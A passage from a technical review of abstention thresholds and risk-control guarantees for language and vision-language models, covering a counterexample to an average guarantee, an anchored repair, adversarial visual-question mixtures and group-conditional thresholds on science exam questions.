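| Score | Share of questions | Answers | Selective risk if the threshold is at the top of the band | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
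| 0 to 0.10 | 10% | all right | 0% | −0.02 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 10% | all wrong | 50% | +0.06 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 40% | all right | 16.7% | −0.02 |
| 0.60 to 1 | 40% | all wrong | 50% | +0.30 |

A threshold meets the target if it is at most 0.125, or between 0.5 and 0.625. The validation set has 25 examples. The running loss depends only on how many of them fall in each band, so there are 3,276 possible combinations. Wang and colleagues calculated the chosen threshold and its expected loss for every combination and weighted each result by the combination's probability, using exact fractions.

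The rule finds a threshold on 46.0% of validation sets, and coverage averages 25.97% when the other sets count as zero. The expected loss is +0.00208, so the average selective risk is

0.20 + 0.00208 / 0.2597 ≈ 0.208

or 20.8%, against a target of 20%.

Suppose, for example, that the four bands of a validation set contain 3, 1, 12 and 9 examples. By the end of the third band, the system has accepted 16 answers with one error, for a running loss of −2.2. The first error in the last band raises the loss to −1.4, which still passes, and the second raises it to −0.6, which doesn't. The threshold is therefore the lowest score in the last band, which is 0.64 on average. The measured risk is 2/17, or 11.8%, but the true risk at 0.64 is 21.9%. This set had only one example in the second band, where two or three are typical. With four errors there, the system would probably have abstained, but abstaining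 on some sets can't offset answering too much on others.

The counterexample disproves the theorem, but it isn't evidence that the rule usually misses its target by much. The excess is small, at 0.8 points, and Wang and colleagues examined 33 combinations of distribution and sample size before choosing this one. The counterexample also depends on how one reads the rule. The published algorithm sets the threshold at an observed score, as above. The published formula, taken literally, allows the threshold to rise to the next observed score, which makes the average selective risk about 25.0%.

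### How far the threshold moves when one example is removed

To complete the proof, Angelopoulos compares losses on examples that helped choose the threshold with losses on examples that didn't. This involves leaving out each of n + 1 labelled examples in turn, choosing a threshold on the other n, and recording the loss on the example left out. By exchangeability, the average of these losses has the same expected value as the loss on a new question after deployment. Angelopoulos then chooses one threshold using all n + 1 examples and records its average loss on them. If the left-out losses are higher by at most β on average, the deployed rule's expected loss is at most β above the full-data threshold's expected loss on those examples.

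For abstention, β depends on how many places in the ranking the threshold moves when one example disappears. On the ten examples above, the uncertified rule stops at rank 7. Without the error at rank 4, it would stop at rank 9, two places further down. Let K be the largest such move over all the examples that could be left out. Angelopoulos proves that

β ≤ 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

K is large when the running error rate stays near the target for a long stretch of the ranking, because a single example can then move the last passing rank by many places. With a good confidence score, the error rate crosses the target quickly and K stays small.

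Angelopoulos analyses what is in effect the uncertified rule. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 validation images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimate of β was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, the uncorrected rule's accuracy was just under 90%, and the accuracy of a version tightened by β was slightly above it. This fits the random-split experiments on visual questions, where average gaps were a fraction of a percentage point. However, the rule can still miss its target on about half of all validation sets.

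The result has two weak points in practice. The estimate of β came from the bootstrap, which resamples the validation examples, and Angelopoulos leaves open whether that estimate carries a guarantee. The paper also adds β directly to the selective risk. Wang and colleagues point out that the identity above requires dividing β by the coverage first, so at 60% coverage a β of 0.006 would allow the selective risk to rise by one percentage point.

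The same comparison explains the counterexample. With all 26 examples, the average loss at the chosen threshold is −0.0227, which gives a safety margin of 0.0227. The left-out examples do worse by 0.0248, slightly more than the margin, so their loss is positive, at 0.0021. On another artificial distribution, the margin was 0.032 and the left-out examples did worse by only 0.025, so the rule stayed within its target. But the best general bound that Wang and colleagues could prove allowed the left-out examples to do worse by up to 0.089, which was too loose to certify the rule.

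### Starting from a safe threshold

Wang and colleagues repair the method by limiting the final search. They start from an anchor, a strict threshold whose expected loss is known to be at most −η, and use the validation data to extend it by a limited number of places.

The margin η is the anchor's coverage multiplied by the distance between its selective risk and the target. With a 20% target, an anchor with 60% coverage and a 5% error rate has a margin of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. An anchor that never errs but covers only 2% of questions has a margin of 0.004. The procedure uses separate data for each step:

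1. Use the scores of one set of examples to propose 20 candidate thresholds.
2. On a second, labelled set, compute an upper bound on each candidate's expected loss, so that all 20 bounds hold together with probability 95%. Take the candidate with the largest certified margin as the anchor.
3. Work out the number of places h by which the search may extend the anchor.
4. On the final validation set, check the anchor and the next h scores, and choose the loosest threshold at which the running loss is zero or less. If none qualifies, abstain on everything.

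The limit on h comes from a worst-case count. By symmetry, a new question falls among the first h places beyond the anchor with probability at most h/(n + 1), and accepting it costs at most 1 − α. The anchor's margin covers this cost if

h ≤ (n + 1) · η / (1 − α)

apart from a small correction for validation sets on which the anchor itself fails the check. In one run on CommonsenseQA, η was 0.0806 and n was 2,738, so at a 20% target the search could add 275 places. In the counterexample, the safe threshold at 0.10 has a margin of 0.02. With 25 validation examples this gives h = 0, so the system stays at the anchor and answers 10% of questions without error.

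The guarantee is that, with probability 95% over the data in step 2, the selective risk meets the target on average over final validation sets and new questions. Wang and colleagues derived a second version from the stability comparison. For targets up to one third, the direct version above accepts everything the stability version accepts when both use the same anchor.

### Results on three question sets

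The experiments used four Qwen language models on CommonsenseQA (10,955 questions), ARC-Challenge (2,579 school science questions) and TriviaQA (9,961 questions, answered without looking anything up). For multiple-choice questions, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. For TriviaQA, it was the average negative log-probability of the words in the answer. In each of 100 repetitions, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 10% of the questions to proposing thresholds, 35% to certifying the anchor, 25% to the final choice and 30% to testing. They pooled accepted errors and accepted answers over all repetitions.

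The table shows coverage and selective risk, in percent, at a target of 20%. The last column is for Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction and the same number of labels as the repaired rule.

| Questions | Model | Error rate with no abstention | LEC | Anchor alone | Repaired rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6 | 99.8 / 19.4 | 58.9 / 5.6 | 67.2 / 8.0 | 94.9 / 17.5 |
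| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 100.0 / 16.0 | 67.3 / 5.4 | 77.5 / 7.8 | 99.9 / 16.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3-8B | 21.9 | 94.7 / 20.0 | 54.3 / 7.1 | 60.7 / 8.8 | 88.2 / 17.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3-32B | 18.9 | 99.9 / 18.9 | 62.3 / 6.4 | 70.6 / 8.5 | 96.8 / 17.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 | 99.8 / 10.4 | 80.6 / 4.1 | 92.8 / 7.8 | 99.6 / 10.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-32B | 4.7 | 99.9 / 4.7 | 93.3 / 2.6 | 99.9 / 4.7 | 99.6 / 4.6 |
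| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 9.2 | 99.8 / 9.3 | 84.5 / 3.6 | 97.7 / 8.3 | 99.6 / 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 99.8 / 4.7 | 91.3 / 2.0 | 99.8 / 4.7 | 99.6 / 4.6 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 34.7 / 19.9 | 0.4 / 12.2 | 0.4 / 12.2 | 27.9 / 15.6 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.0 | 63.8 / 20.2 | 37.2 / 9.9 | 39.0 / 10.4 | 57.7 / 16.9 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 37.0 / 20.2 | 5.8 / 10.5 | 5.8 / 10.5 | 30.4 / 15.8 |
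| TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 39.2 / 19.9 | 23.2 / 9.1 | 23.3 / 9.1 | 34.4 / 15.8 |

In seven of the eight multiple-choice cases, the model's error rate without abstaining is below 20%, so it could have answered every question and still met the target. On CommonsenseQA, the repaired rule nonetheless made the models abstain on 22% to 39% of questions, which left the error rate at less than half the target.

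Much of that caution comes from the choice of anchor. The anchor is the threshold with the largest margin, which is usually strict, and the search can extend only a limited distance from it. When Wang and colleagues anchored the search at the loosest certified threshold instead, coverage for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA rose from 77.5% to almost 100%, with an error rate of 16.0%.

The extension accepts more answers by using the gap between the anchor's error rate and the target. For the same model with the original anchor, 23.4% of the answers beyond the anchor were wrong, which is above the target. The overall error rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.8%, because the anchor's error rate was so far below the target.

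On TriviaQA, the method often abstained on every question. At the 20% target, it found a certified anchor in 2 of 100 repetitions for Qwen2.5-7B and in 28 for Qwen3-8B. It nearly always found one for the two larger models, but could typically extend it by only one place for Qwen3-32B, compared with 45 for Qwen2.5-32B. The stability version answered nothing for any of the four models. The direct version also answered nothing at the 5% and 10% targets, while Learn then Test answered 3% to 29% of questions at 10%.

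The problem on TriviaQA was the small margin, not the confidence scores, which separated right from wrong answers about as well there as on CommonsenseQA. For Qwen2.5-32B, the measured margin on TriviaQA was 0.039, of which the allowance for sampling error used up 0.022. On CommonsenseQA, the margin was 0.099 and the allowance was 0.018. The bound uses only the range and average of the loss over all questions, so the allowance is about the same however few questions the system answers.

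Across all 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, Learn then Test had higher coverage than the repaired rule in 51 and tied in three, where both methods answered no questions. In the other six, all on ARC-Challenge, its coverage was lower by about a quarter of a percentage point. Its guarantee also applies to the particular threshold deployed, rather than only on average. On this evidence, a proven guarantee on the average error rate gives no extra coverage.

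The original *LEC* rule had the highest coverage in most cases but exceeded its target in 21 of the 60 combinations, 13 of them on TriviaQA. Most of these excesses could be due to chance, because only four of the 95% intervals that Wang and colleagues computed for the variation between splits lay entirely above the target. The earlier paper had found no excesses, but it averaged error rates across splits, and its formula counts a split with no answers as having zero error, which can hide excesses at low coverage.

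The largest misses came where coverage was lowest. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, the four models had these results:

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk | Average loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6% | 7.3% | +0.0006 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 6.5% | +0.0007 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.4% | 6.3% | +0.0011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 5.2% | +0.0003 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, six excess errors per 10,000 questions raised the error rate to almost 1.5 times the target. At the 20% target, Qwen2.5-32B made about 15 excess errors per 10,000 questions, but it answered 64% of the questions, so its selective risk was only 0.2 percentage points above the target.

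## Adversarial visual questions mixed into the test set

The average guarantees for language models assume that new questions come from the same source as the validation questions. Users may also ask trick questions or other kinds of questions that the model handles badly. In 2023, Dancette and colleagues chose thresholds on ordinary questions about photographs, then applied them to test sets that included questions written to make models fail.

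### The mixtures and the systems

The ordinary questions came from VQA v2 and the difficult ones from AdVQA, whose writers tested questions on a strong model and kept valid ones that it got wrong. Both datasets use the same collection of photographs, so they differ in their questions. After removing photographs that the models had trained on, Dancette and colleagues had 5,008 adversarial questions. They added 45,000, 10,000, 5,000 or 2,500 randomly chosen ordinary test questions, which made the adversarial share about 10%, 33%, 50% or 67%. They reused the thresholds from their in-distribution test, which they had chosen on ordinary validation questions.

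The 15 systems were also the same, combining three models with either MaxProb or a Selector. They trained the Selector in three ways:

- **Reserved questions.** The answering model trains on 443,757 questions and the Selector on another 86,138.
- **Own answers.** Both train on all 529,895 questions, so the Selector may learn from answers that are unusually good. CLIP-ViL was right on 87% of its training questions but only 71% of test questions.
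- **Peers.** In Learning from Your Peers, the method that the paper proposes, both again train on all the questions, but the Selector's labels come from ten other copies of the model, each tested on the tenth of the data that it had not trained on.

### Results with 10% adversarial questions

The table gives risk and coverage in percent for a 1% target. The results for OFA-Large are averages over five training runs.

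| Model | Confidence score | Risk, ordinary questions | Coverage, ordinary questions | Risk, 10% mixture | Coverage, 10% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | MaxProb, smaller training set | 0.86 | 3.49 | 1.83 | 3.21 |
| CLIP-ViL | Selector, reserved questions | 0.72 | 13.26 | 0.95 | 12.14 |
| CLIP-ViL | MaxProb, full training set | 1.08 | 6.67 | 1.59 | 6.11 |
| CLIP-ViL | Selector, own answers | 1.10 | 7.60 | 1.52 | 6.97 |
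| CLIP-ViL | Selector, peers | 0.85 | 16.78 | 1.14 | 15.26 |
| OFA-Base | MaxProb, smaller training set | 1.18 | 5.32 | 1.69 | 4.88 |
| OFA-Base | Selector, reserved questions | 1.05 | 24.54 | 1.43 | 22.60 |
| OFA-Base | MaxProb, full training set | 0.82 | 4.32 | 1.30 | 3.95 |
| OFA-Base | Selector, own answers | 1.14 | 27.88 | 1.60 | 25.72 |
| OFA-Base | Selector, peers | 1.00 | 27.84 | 1.38 | 25.61 |
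| OFA-Large | MaxProb, smaller training set | 0.99 | 20.46 | 1.58 | 18.93 |
| OFA-Large | Selector, reserved questions | 1.10 | 32.01 | 1.56 | 29.66 |
| OFA-Large | MaxProb, full training set | 1.01 | 15.06 | 1.57 | 13.90 |
| OFA-Large | Selector, own answers | 1.00 | 31.45 | 1.52 | 29.05 |
| OFA-Large | Selector, peers | 0.99 | 32.79 | 1.47 | 30.17 |

At a 1% target, the risk rose for every system, to between 0.95% and 1.83%, and 14 of the 15 missed the target. The average risk rose from 0.99% to 1.48%. It rose from 4.92% to 6.25% at a 5% target and from 9.97% to 11.94% at a 10% target, and all 15 systems missed both. The average excess was larger in percentage points at looser targets but smaller relative to the target, falling from about half of the 1% target to about a fifth of the 10% target.

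Coverage at the 1% target fell by less than three points in every case, so the abstention rate again gave little warning.

### Selective risk in a mixture

The error rate in a mixture depends on how many questions of each kind the system answers. Let w be the adversarial share of the questions asked. At a fixed threshold, let φₒ and Rₒ be the coverage and selective risk on ordinary questions, and φₐ and Rₐ the same quantities on adversarial ones. The coverage of the mixture is

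φ = (1 − w) · φₒ + w · φₐ

and its selective risk is the share of questions answered wrongly divided by the share answered:

R = [ (1 − w) · φₒ · Rₒ + w · φₐ · Rₐ ] / φ

If s is the adversarial share of the *answers*, which is w · φₐ / φ, this simplifies to

R = Rₒ + s · (Rₐ − Rₒ)

A system that abstained on every adversarial question would have s = 0 and keep its original risk. At a 1% target, however, even a very small s can raise the error rate substantially. If half of the system's answers to adversarial questions are wrong, two such answers in every hundred are enough to roughly double the error rate.

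The published figures allow a rough calculation of φₐ and Rₐ. CLIP-ViL with MaxProb and the smaller training set answered 3.49% of ordinary questions, which contributes 0.9 × 3.49 = 3.141 points to the coverage of the mixture. The total was 3.21, so adversarial questions contributed the other 0.069 points. Dividing by their 10% share gives φₐ ≈ 0.7%. The same subtraction for the errors gives

Rₐ ≈ (3.21 × 1.83% − 3.141 × 0.86%) / 0.069 ≈ 46%

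The system therefore abstained on more than 99% of the 5,008 adversarial questions, but it got about 16 of its roughly 35 answers wrong. Those errors more than doubled the total, from about 14 to about 30.

This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a small difference between two large numbers. Rounding in the published figures alone would allow an error rate anywhere from 40% to 54%. Sampling matters more, because the system should answer about 1,570 of the 45,000 ordinary questions, but that number varies by about 30 between random samples, which is nearly as many as the 35 adversarial answers. The number of extra errors is more certain, at about 16, give or take 3.

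Error estimates are steadier for systems with higher coverage. OFA-Large with the peer-trained Selector answered about 6.6% of adversarial questions, or 330, and got about 23% of those wrong. Allowing for sampling, the error rate is probably between 19% and 30%. Adversarial questions made up about 2% of this system's answers but a third of its errors.

A certified rule would not have prevented this, because its margin covers only sampling error. OFA-Large answered about 7,200 validation questions at this threshold. With a tolerance of 10% and a single threshold fixed in advance, a Clopper–Pearson bound would allow about 60 errors, a measured risk of 0.84%. That is 0.16 percentage points below the 1% target, but the adversarial questions raised the risk by 0.48 points.

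### Larger shares of adversarial questions

Dancette and colleagues plot the achieved risk at a 1% target for all the mixtures, on an axis that runs to 9%. The risk rises steeply as the share of adversarial questions grows. For all three models, the peer-trained Selector stays closer to the target than MaxProb does. CLIP-ViL stays closer than either size of OFA, but it also answers fewer questions.

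The mixture formula shows roughly how fast the risk should grow. The table uses the estimates above for OFA-Large with the peer-trained Selector and varies only w. The first row matches the measured result because the estimates come from that result, and the other rows are predictions.

| Adversarial share of questions | Coverage | Adversarial share of answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
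| 10% | 30.2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 33% | 24.1% | 9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 19.7% | 17% | 4.7% |
| 67% | 15.3% | 29% | 7.3% |

Even when two thirds of the questions are adversarial, the system abstains on most of them, and they make up less than a third of the questions it answers. Its error rate is still more than seven times the target.

### Effective Reliability

Two systems are hard to compare when they differ in both risk and coverage. Whitehead and colleagues had introduced a single score for this purpose, Effective Reliability. It uses the scoring rule from their experiment with ten random seeds, except that the user chooses the penalty c for an answer that earns no credit. In that experiment, c was 100. The score Φ_c is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100 in the published tables, and the threshold is again the one with the highest validation score. A system that always abstains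 scores zero, so a negative score means that users would have been better off without any answers.

If every answer is either right or wrong, the score is zero when the error rate among answers is 1/(1 + c), or about 1% when c = 100. The best threshold is stricter than one chosen for a 1% risk target because it excludes each question whose answer has more than about a 1% chance of being wrong, so the average error rate is lower. This stricter threshold is why 10 of the 15 systems still had positive scores in the 10% mixture.

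The table shows scores at a cost of 100 for systems trained on all the questions.

| Model | Confidence score | Ordinary only | 10% adversarial | 33% | 50% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | MaxProb | 2.59 | −0.93 | −9.79 | −15.61 | −21.99 |
| CLIP-ViL | Selector, peers | 9.74 | 7.12 | 3.40 | −0.04 | −0.89 |
| OFA-Base | MaxProb | 7.29 | 0.53 | −19.21 | −31.48 | −44.75 |
| OFA-Base | Selector, peers | 16.30 | 10.88 | −2.81 | −11.27 | −20.65 |
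| OFA-Large | MaxProb | 6.29 | −2.46 | −26.60 | −40.93 | −56.21 |
| OFA-Large | Selector, own answers | 16.08 | 4.92 | −23.92 | −43.03 | −61.53 |
| OFA-Large | Selector, peers | 18.78 | 10.34 | −12.91 | −29.46 | −44.52 |

Dancette and colleagues write that every method falls below zero once a third or more of the questions are adversarial. Their own results contain one exception, CLIP-ViL with the peer-trained Selector, which scored +3.40 in the 33% mixture. That mixture has about 15,000 questions, and each wrong answer lowers the score by 0.67 points, so six more wrong answers would have made this score negative too.

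The best system on ordinary questions, OFA-Large with the peer-trained Selector, lost 63 points between the first column and the last, while CLIP-ViL with the same kind of Selector lost fewer than 11. Dancette and colleagues remark that the better models lose more when their threshold has to carry over. This is probably partly because OFA-Large answers more questions. At the 1% risk threshold, it answered about four times the share of adversarial questions that CLIP-ViL did, and Effective Reliability counts every wrong answer against the total number of questions asked.

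### Why a better score narrows the gap but does not close it

A system can miss its risk target because it ranks its answers badly or because its threshold is badly placed, and the two problems need different remedies. The highest coverage possible at 1% risk, computed with the test labels, helps distinguish them. For CLIP-ViL with MaxProb and the smaller training set, it was 0.00% in the 10% mixture, because some wrong answers ranked so high that no useful threshold could have met the target. For OFA-Large with the peer-trained Selector, it was 25.4%, while the validation threshold let the system answer 30.2% of questions. A useful threshold existed in this case, but it could not be found from ordinary validation questions.

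A better score ranks confidently wrong answers lower, so fewer of them pass a given threshold. But the validation set contains no adversarial questions, so the threshold is set where ordinary answers alone reach 1% risk. If the adversarial answers that pass are wrong more than 1% of the time, they push the average risk above the target.

Even a score equal to the true probability of being right, for both kinds of question, would not fully solve this. Every answered question would have an error probability no higher than the cutoff, which would limit how far the error rate could rise. But Franc and colleagues showed that the cutoff can be well above the target, because easy questions bring the average error down. A mixture with fewer easy questions would raise the average towards the cutoff, possibly past the target.

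With larger shares of adversarial questions, the ranking fails as well. The best coverage at 1% risk for OFA-Large with the peer-trained Selector was 9.4% in the 33% mixture, 3.5% in the 50% mixture and 0.08% in the 67% mixture. Dancette and colleagues gave the Selector a measure of how far each question lay from the training data, but this changed coverage at 1% risk by less than one percentage point in a 10% mixture. Training the Selector on additional questions from two other datasets didn't help either.

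How well the score distinguishes the new questions from the ordinary ones matters more than how hard the new questions are. Dancette and colleagues also made mixtures with VizWiz, a dataset of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own phone photographs. If it never abstained, OFA-Base would answer 48% of questions correctly in a half-and-half mixture with VizWiz and 59% in one with AdVQA. But with a Selector trained on reserved questions, it could answer 9.3% of the VizWiz mixture at 1% risk and only 3.2% of the AdVQA mixture. The VizWiz questions look quite different from the ordinary ones, so the Selector can mostly reject them.

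### Newer models

In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tested more recent models on AdVQA, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. Their method requires the answering model to return close-up crops of the image as evidence. A small selector then estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether they support the answer.

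The new models answer many more of these questions correctly, 72% for o3 and 81% for Gemini 3 Pro, but they can still barely meet strict error targets. The table gives the highest coverage at each error rate, found using the test labels, on 10,000 AdVQA questions with no ordinary questions mixed in.

| Model | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 15% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.2% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
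| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 78.9% | 100% |

Some of the errors at the top of the ranking may be disputes about labels, because an answer counts as right only if a language model judges that it matches the most common human answer.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested a fixed threshold on o3's answers to AdVQA. They had chosen it on 3,695 answers that a weaker model, Pixel-Reasoner, gave to multiple-choice questions about other photographs. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, Effective Reliability was 14.3 for their selector and 8.4 for one trained only on whether answers were right. But o3 got 72.4% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 17 by answering everything (72.4 − 2 × 27.6). The transferred thresholds were too cautious at this penalty, because the system abstained on questions that were worth answering on average. o3's higher accuracy may explain the excess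 caution, since the test changed the model as well as the questions. At a penalty of 100, the average score over AdVQA and four other datasets could be negative, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach conclude that their results "do not establish OOD risk control", meaning control of the error rate on unfamiliar data.

Harder inputs don't always raise selective risk. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames and then with only 6. Without abstention, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. With the threshold fixed at a stated confidence of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but selective risk was almost unchanged, at 9.4% and then 9.3%. Evidently, the model's confidence fell below the threshold on enough of the questions that had become too hard. However, the model gave fewer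 than 200 answers in each condition at this threshold, so the test could easily have missed a rise of a few percentage points.

Thresholds can also keep their error targets when the training data differs from the test data. In *Knowing When to Answer*, Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos of musical performances. They trained it on a version of the dataset with balanced answers and tested it on a version in which some answers were far more common than others. At targets from 1% to 20%, the achieved risk was within 0.4 percentage points of the target. They set aside a fifth of the test data for choosing thresholds, so the validation questions probably had the same imbalance as the test questions.

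## Science exam questions: a changed mix of difficulty, prompt or subject

A threshold can miss its error target when the test data include a new kind of question, such as adversarial ones, or when only the proportions of existing kinds change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this change in proportions and several other changes on three small language models, with a 10% error target and a tolerance of δ = 5%.

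Most of their tests use 1,172 multiple-choice school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They randomly split these into validation and test halves 500 times. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its chosen option. On each validation half, they computed a Clopper–Pearson bound at 100 thresholds, spaced evenly through the ranked scores, and used the loosest threshold that passed. They call this conformal risk control, which usually refers to a guarantee that holds on average, but their method aims for one that holds with high probability.

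### Too many violations without any shift

With random splits and nothing else changed, the single threshold gave these results, in percent:

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Coverage | Mean risk | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 84.9 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 69.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

The mean risk is well below 10%, but the violation rate is about twice the tolerance. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess violations to the small validation half, about 586 questions, which they say makes the bound loose. But a loose upper bound is higher than necessary, so it would make the rule reject acceptable thresholds, abstain more and miss its target less often. Their own results confirm this. When they halved δ, which raises every bound, the violation rate for Qwen fell from 11.0% to 5.4%, and coverage fell only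 to 83.0%.

A more likely cause is that the rule does not correct for searching over 100 thresholds. In simulations with cancer patients, Sesia and Svetnik found that the same kind of rule could fail almost twice as often as its tolerance allowed. *COIN* (2025), an earlier method for question answering, also picks the loosest threshold whose bound passes.

At its average coverage, Qwen answers about 498 of the 586 validation questions. The uncorrected bound accepts up to 38 errors among them, and correcting it by dividing δ among 100 thresholds would lower the limit to about 28. Adding candidate thresholds can only leave the loosest passing threshold where it is or replace it with a looser one, although Salem and colleagues argue in a proof that a finer grid "can only tighten the selected threshold".

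Noise in the test half also adds violations, because Salem and colleagues count a violation when the measured risk exceeds the target, while the guarantee concerns true risk. With 498 answers, a threshold with a true risk of 9% has a measured risk above 10% on about 23% of test sets. Zhou and Wang overlook this difference when they write that a certified rule's measured test risk exceeds the target with probability at most δ.

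Noise of this kind is probably not enough by itself to explain the violations. Suppose somebody fixes one threshold in advance and draws separate validation and test sets of 498 answers each. Whatever the threshold's true risk, the chance that it passes on the validation set and then exceeds 10% on the test set is at most about 4%.

Both halves come from one fixed pool, however, so a validation half with unusually few errors leaves more for the test half. Suppose that at some threshold the model answers 498 questions in each half and gets 88 wrong in total, an error rate of 8.8%. The threshold passes only if at most 38 of those errors fall in the validation half, which happens in about 11% of splits. The test half then has at least 50 errors, an error rate above 10%. The threshold therefore violates the target on every split where it passes, even though its error rate over the whole pool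 is within the target.

A different pool could have the opposite effect. With 70 errors instead of 88, a violation would require at most 20 of the errors to fall in the validation half, which almost never happens. Over many pools the effect averages out, because two random halves of a fresh pool behave like independent samples. An unlucky pool is a weak explanation on its own because all three models had similar excesses, although they answered the same questions. The missing correction for the search probably matters most, but the published figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

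### What a violation rate estimates

A violation rate from repeated splits estimates how often a test half of this size, drawn from this pool, would have an error rate above the target. The tolerance δ instead limits the share of fresh validation sets that lead to a threshold whose true risk is too high. More splits make the violation rate more precise for these 1,172 questions, but they don't turn it into an estimate of that share. With 500 splits, the standard error of an 11% violation rate is about 1.4 percentage points. Balaji names resplitting a fixed sample as a limitation of his own experiments, and he used simulations because real test sets are too small to show whether a particular threshold is wrong.

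Sesia and Svetnik fitted a statistical model of how much measured event rates vary in small groups of selected patients, and used it to estimate how often the true risk exceeded the target.

A violation rate can also be misleading when the system abstains on every question in some splits. In one test, Salem and colleagues used the confidence score from a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict whether an answer is right. Coverage was 5.0%, mean risk 1.3% and the violation rate 10%. Risk was above the 10% target in the violating splits, so they added at least 1.0 point (10% × 10%) to the mean, and the other 90% of splits averaged about 0.3% or less. In most of those, the system probably abstained on everything and scored zero, so the violation rate among splits with any answers was probably far above 10%.

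Using few splits adds further noise. In an earlier version of the experiment with 50 splits, one compressed Llama model had a violation rate of 24%. With 500 splits, its rate was 11%.

### A harder mix of questions

To change the mix, Salem and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's uncertainty score into three equal bands, which they called easy, medium and hard. The validation set contained a third of each, while the test set was 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. The table gives results in percent for a single threshold and for a separate threshold in each band.

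| Model | Mean risk, single threshold | Violation rate, single threshold | Mean risk, band thresholds | Violation rate, band thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.9 | 47 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 32 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.1 | 15 | 4.7 | 11 |

Qwen's mean risk rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, just within the target, but nearly half of the splits missed the target. The difficulty bands are ranges of the same score that the threshold is applied to, so at 84.9% coverage the system answers all the easy and medium questions and a little over half of the hard ones. By a rough calculation, the risk rose because hard questions went from about 21% of its answers in the original mix to 35% in the new one. The system would then get somewhat more than 20% of the hard questions it answers wrong, and about 3% of the rest.

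Defining difficulty by the model's own score could exaggerate the problem, because a harder mix then has more high-uncertainty questions by definition. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test with bands based on a different model's score. With the single threshold, the violation rate fell to 31% for Qwen but rose to 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma. Separate thresholds reduced it to between 2% and 7%.

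Larger changes in difficulty had larger effects. When difficulty was defined by another model and the threshold was chosen only on easy questions, Qwen had an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. When difficulty was defined by the model's own score, no threshold passed on hard questions alone, so the system abstained on every easy question too. A threshold chosen on easy questions would have let it answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

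### A target for each group

The 47% is the share of splits in which the overall error rate exceeded 10%, although the study's introduction describes it as violations of a per-group target. If every group meets the target, the overall rate meets it for any mix of those groups, but the overall rate can also meet it when some groups don't. With a single threshold, at least one difficulty band had an error rate above 10% in 70% to 96% of splits, depending on the model and the mix.

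Separate thresholds solve much of this problem, but they need a correction for testing several groups, and small groups may have too few examples to certify anything. Salem and colleagues propose a hierarchy of groups to deal with both:

1. Divide the questions by subject, and each subject by difficulty. Drop any group with fewer than 30 validation questions.
2. Divide δ equally among all the groups, including the full dataset. ARC-Challenge has only one subject label, so there are five groups, two of them identical, and each gets 1%.
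3. Choose thresholds for the smallest groups first.
4. Choose the threshold for each larger group using only the validation questions that its subgroups left unanswered.
5. Send each new question to its smallest group. If its score doesn't pass there, try the next larger group, and abstain if it passes nowhere.

Step 4 is necessary because the remaining questions are usually harder than average. It also weakens the guarantee, because the same data are used to determine which questions remain and to set the next threshold. Salem and colleagues offer a stricter version with separate validation data for each level, which reduced coverage on ARC-Challenge by up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither version corrects for the search over 100 thresholds within each group.

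The hierarchy removed every violation on the unshifted questions for two of the three models, but greatly reduced coverage. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, hierarchy | Mean risk, hierarchy | Violation rate, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9 | 47.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 47.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

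Coverage fell by 37 points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. Dividing δ among the groups accounts for about 11 of Qwen's 37 points. Without that division, Qwen's coverage was 58.4%, still with no violations.

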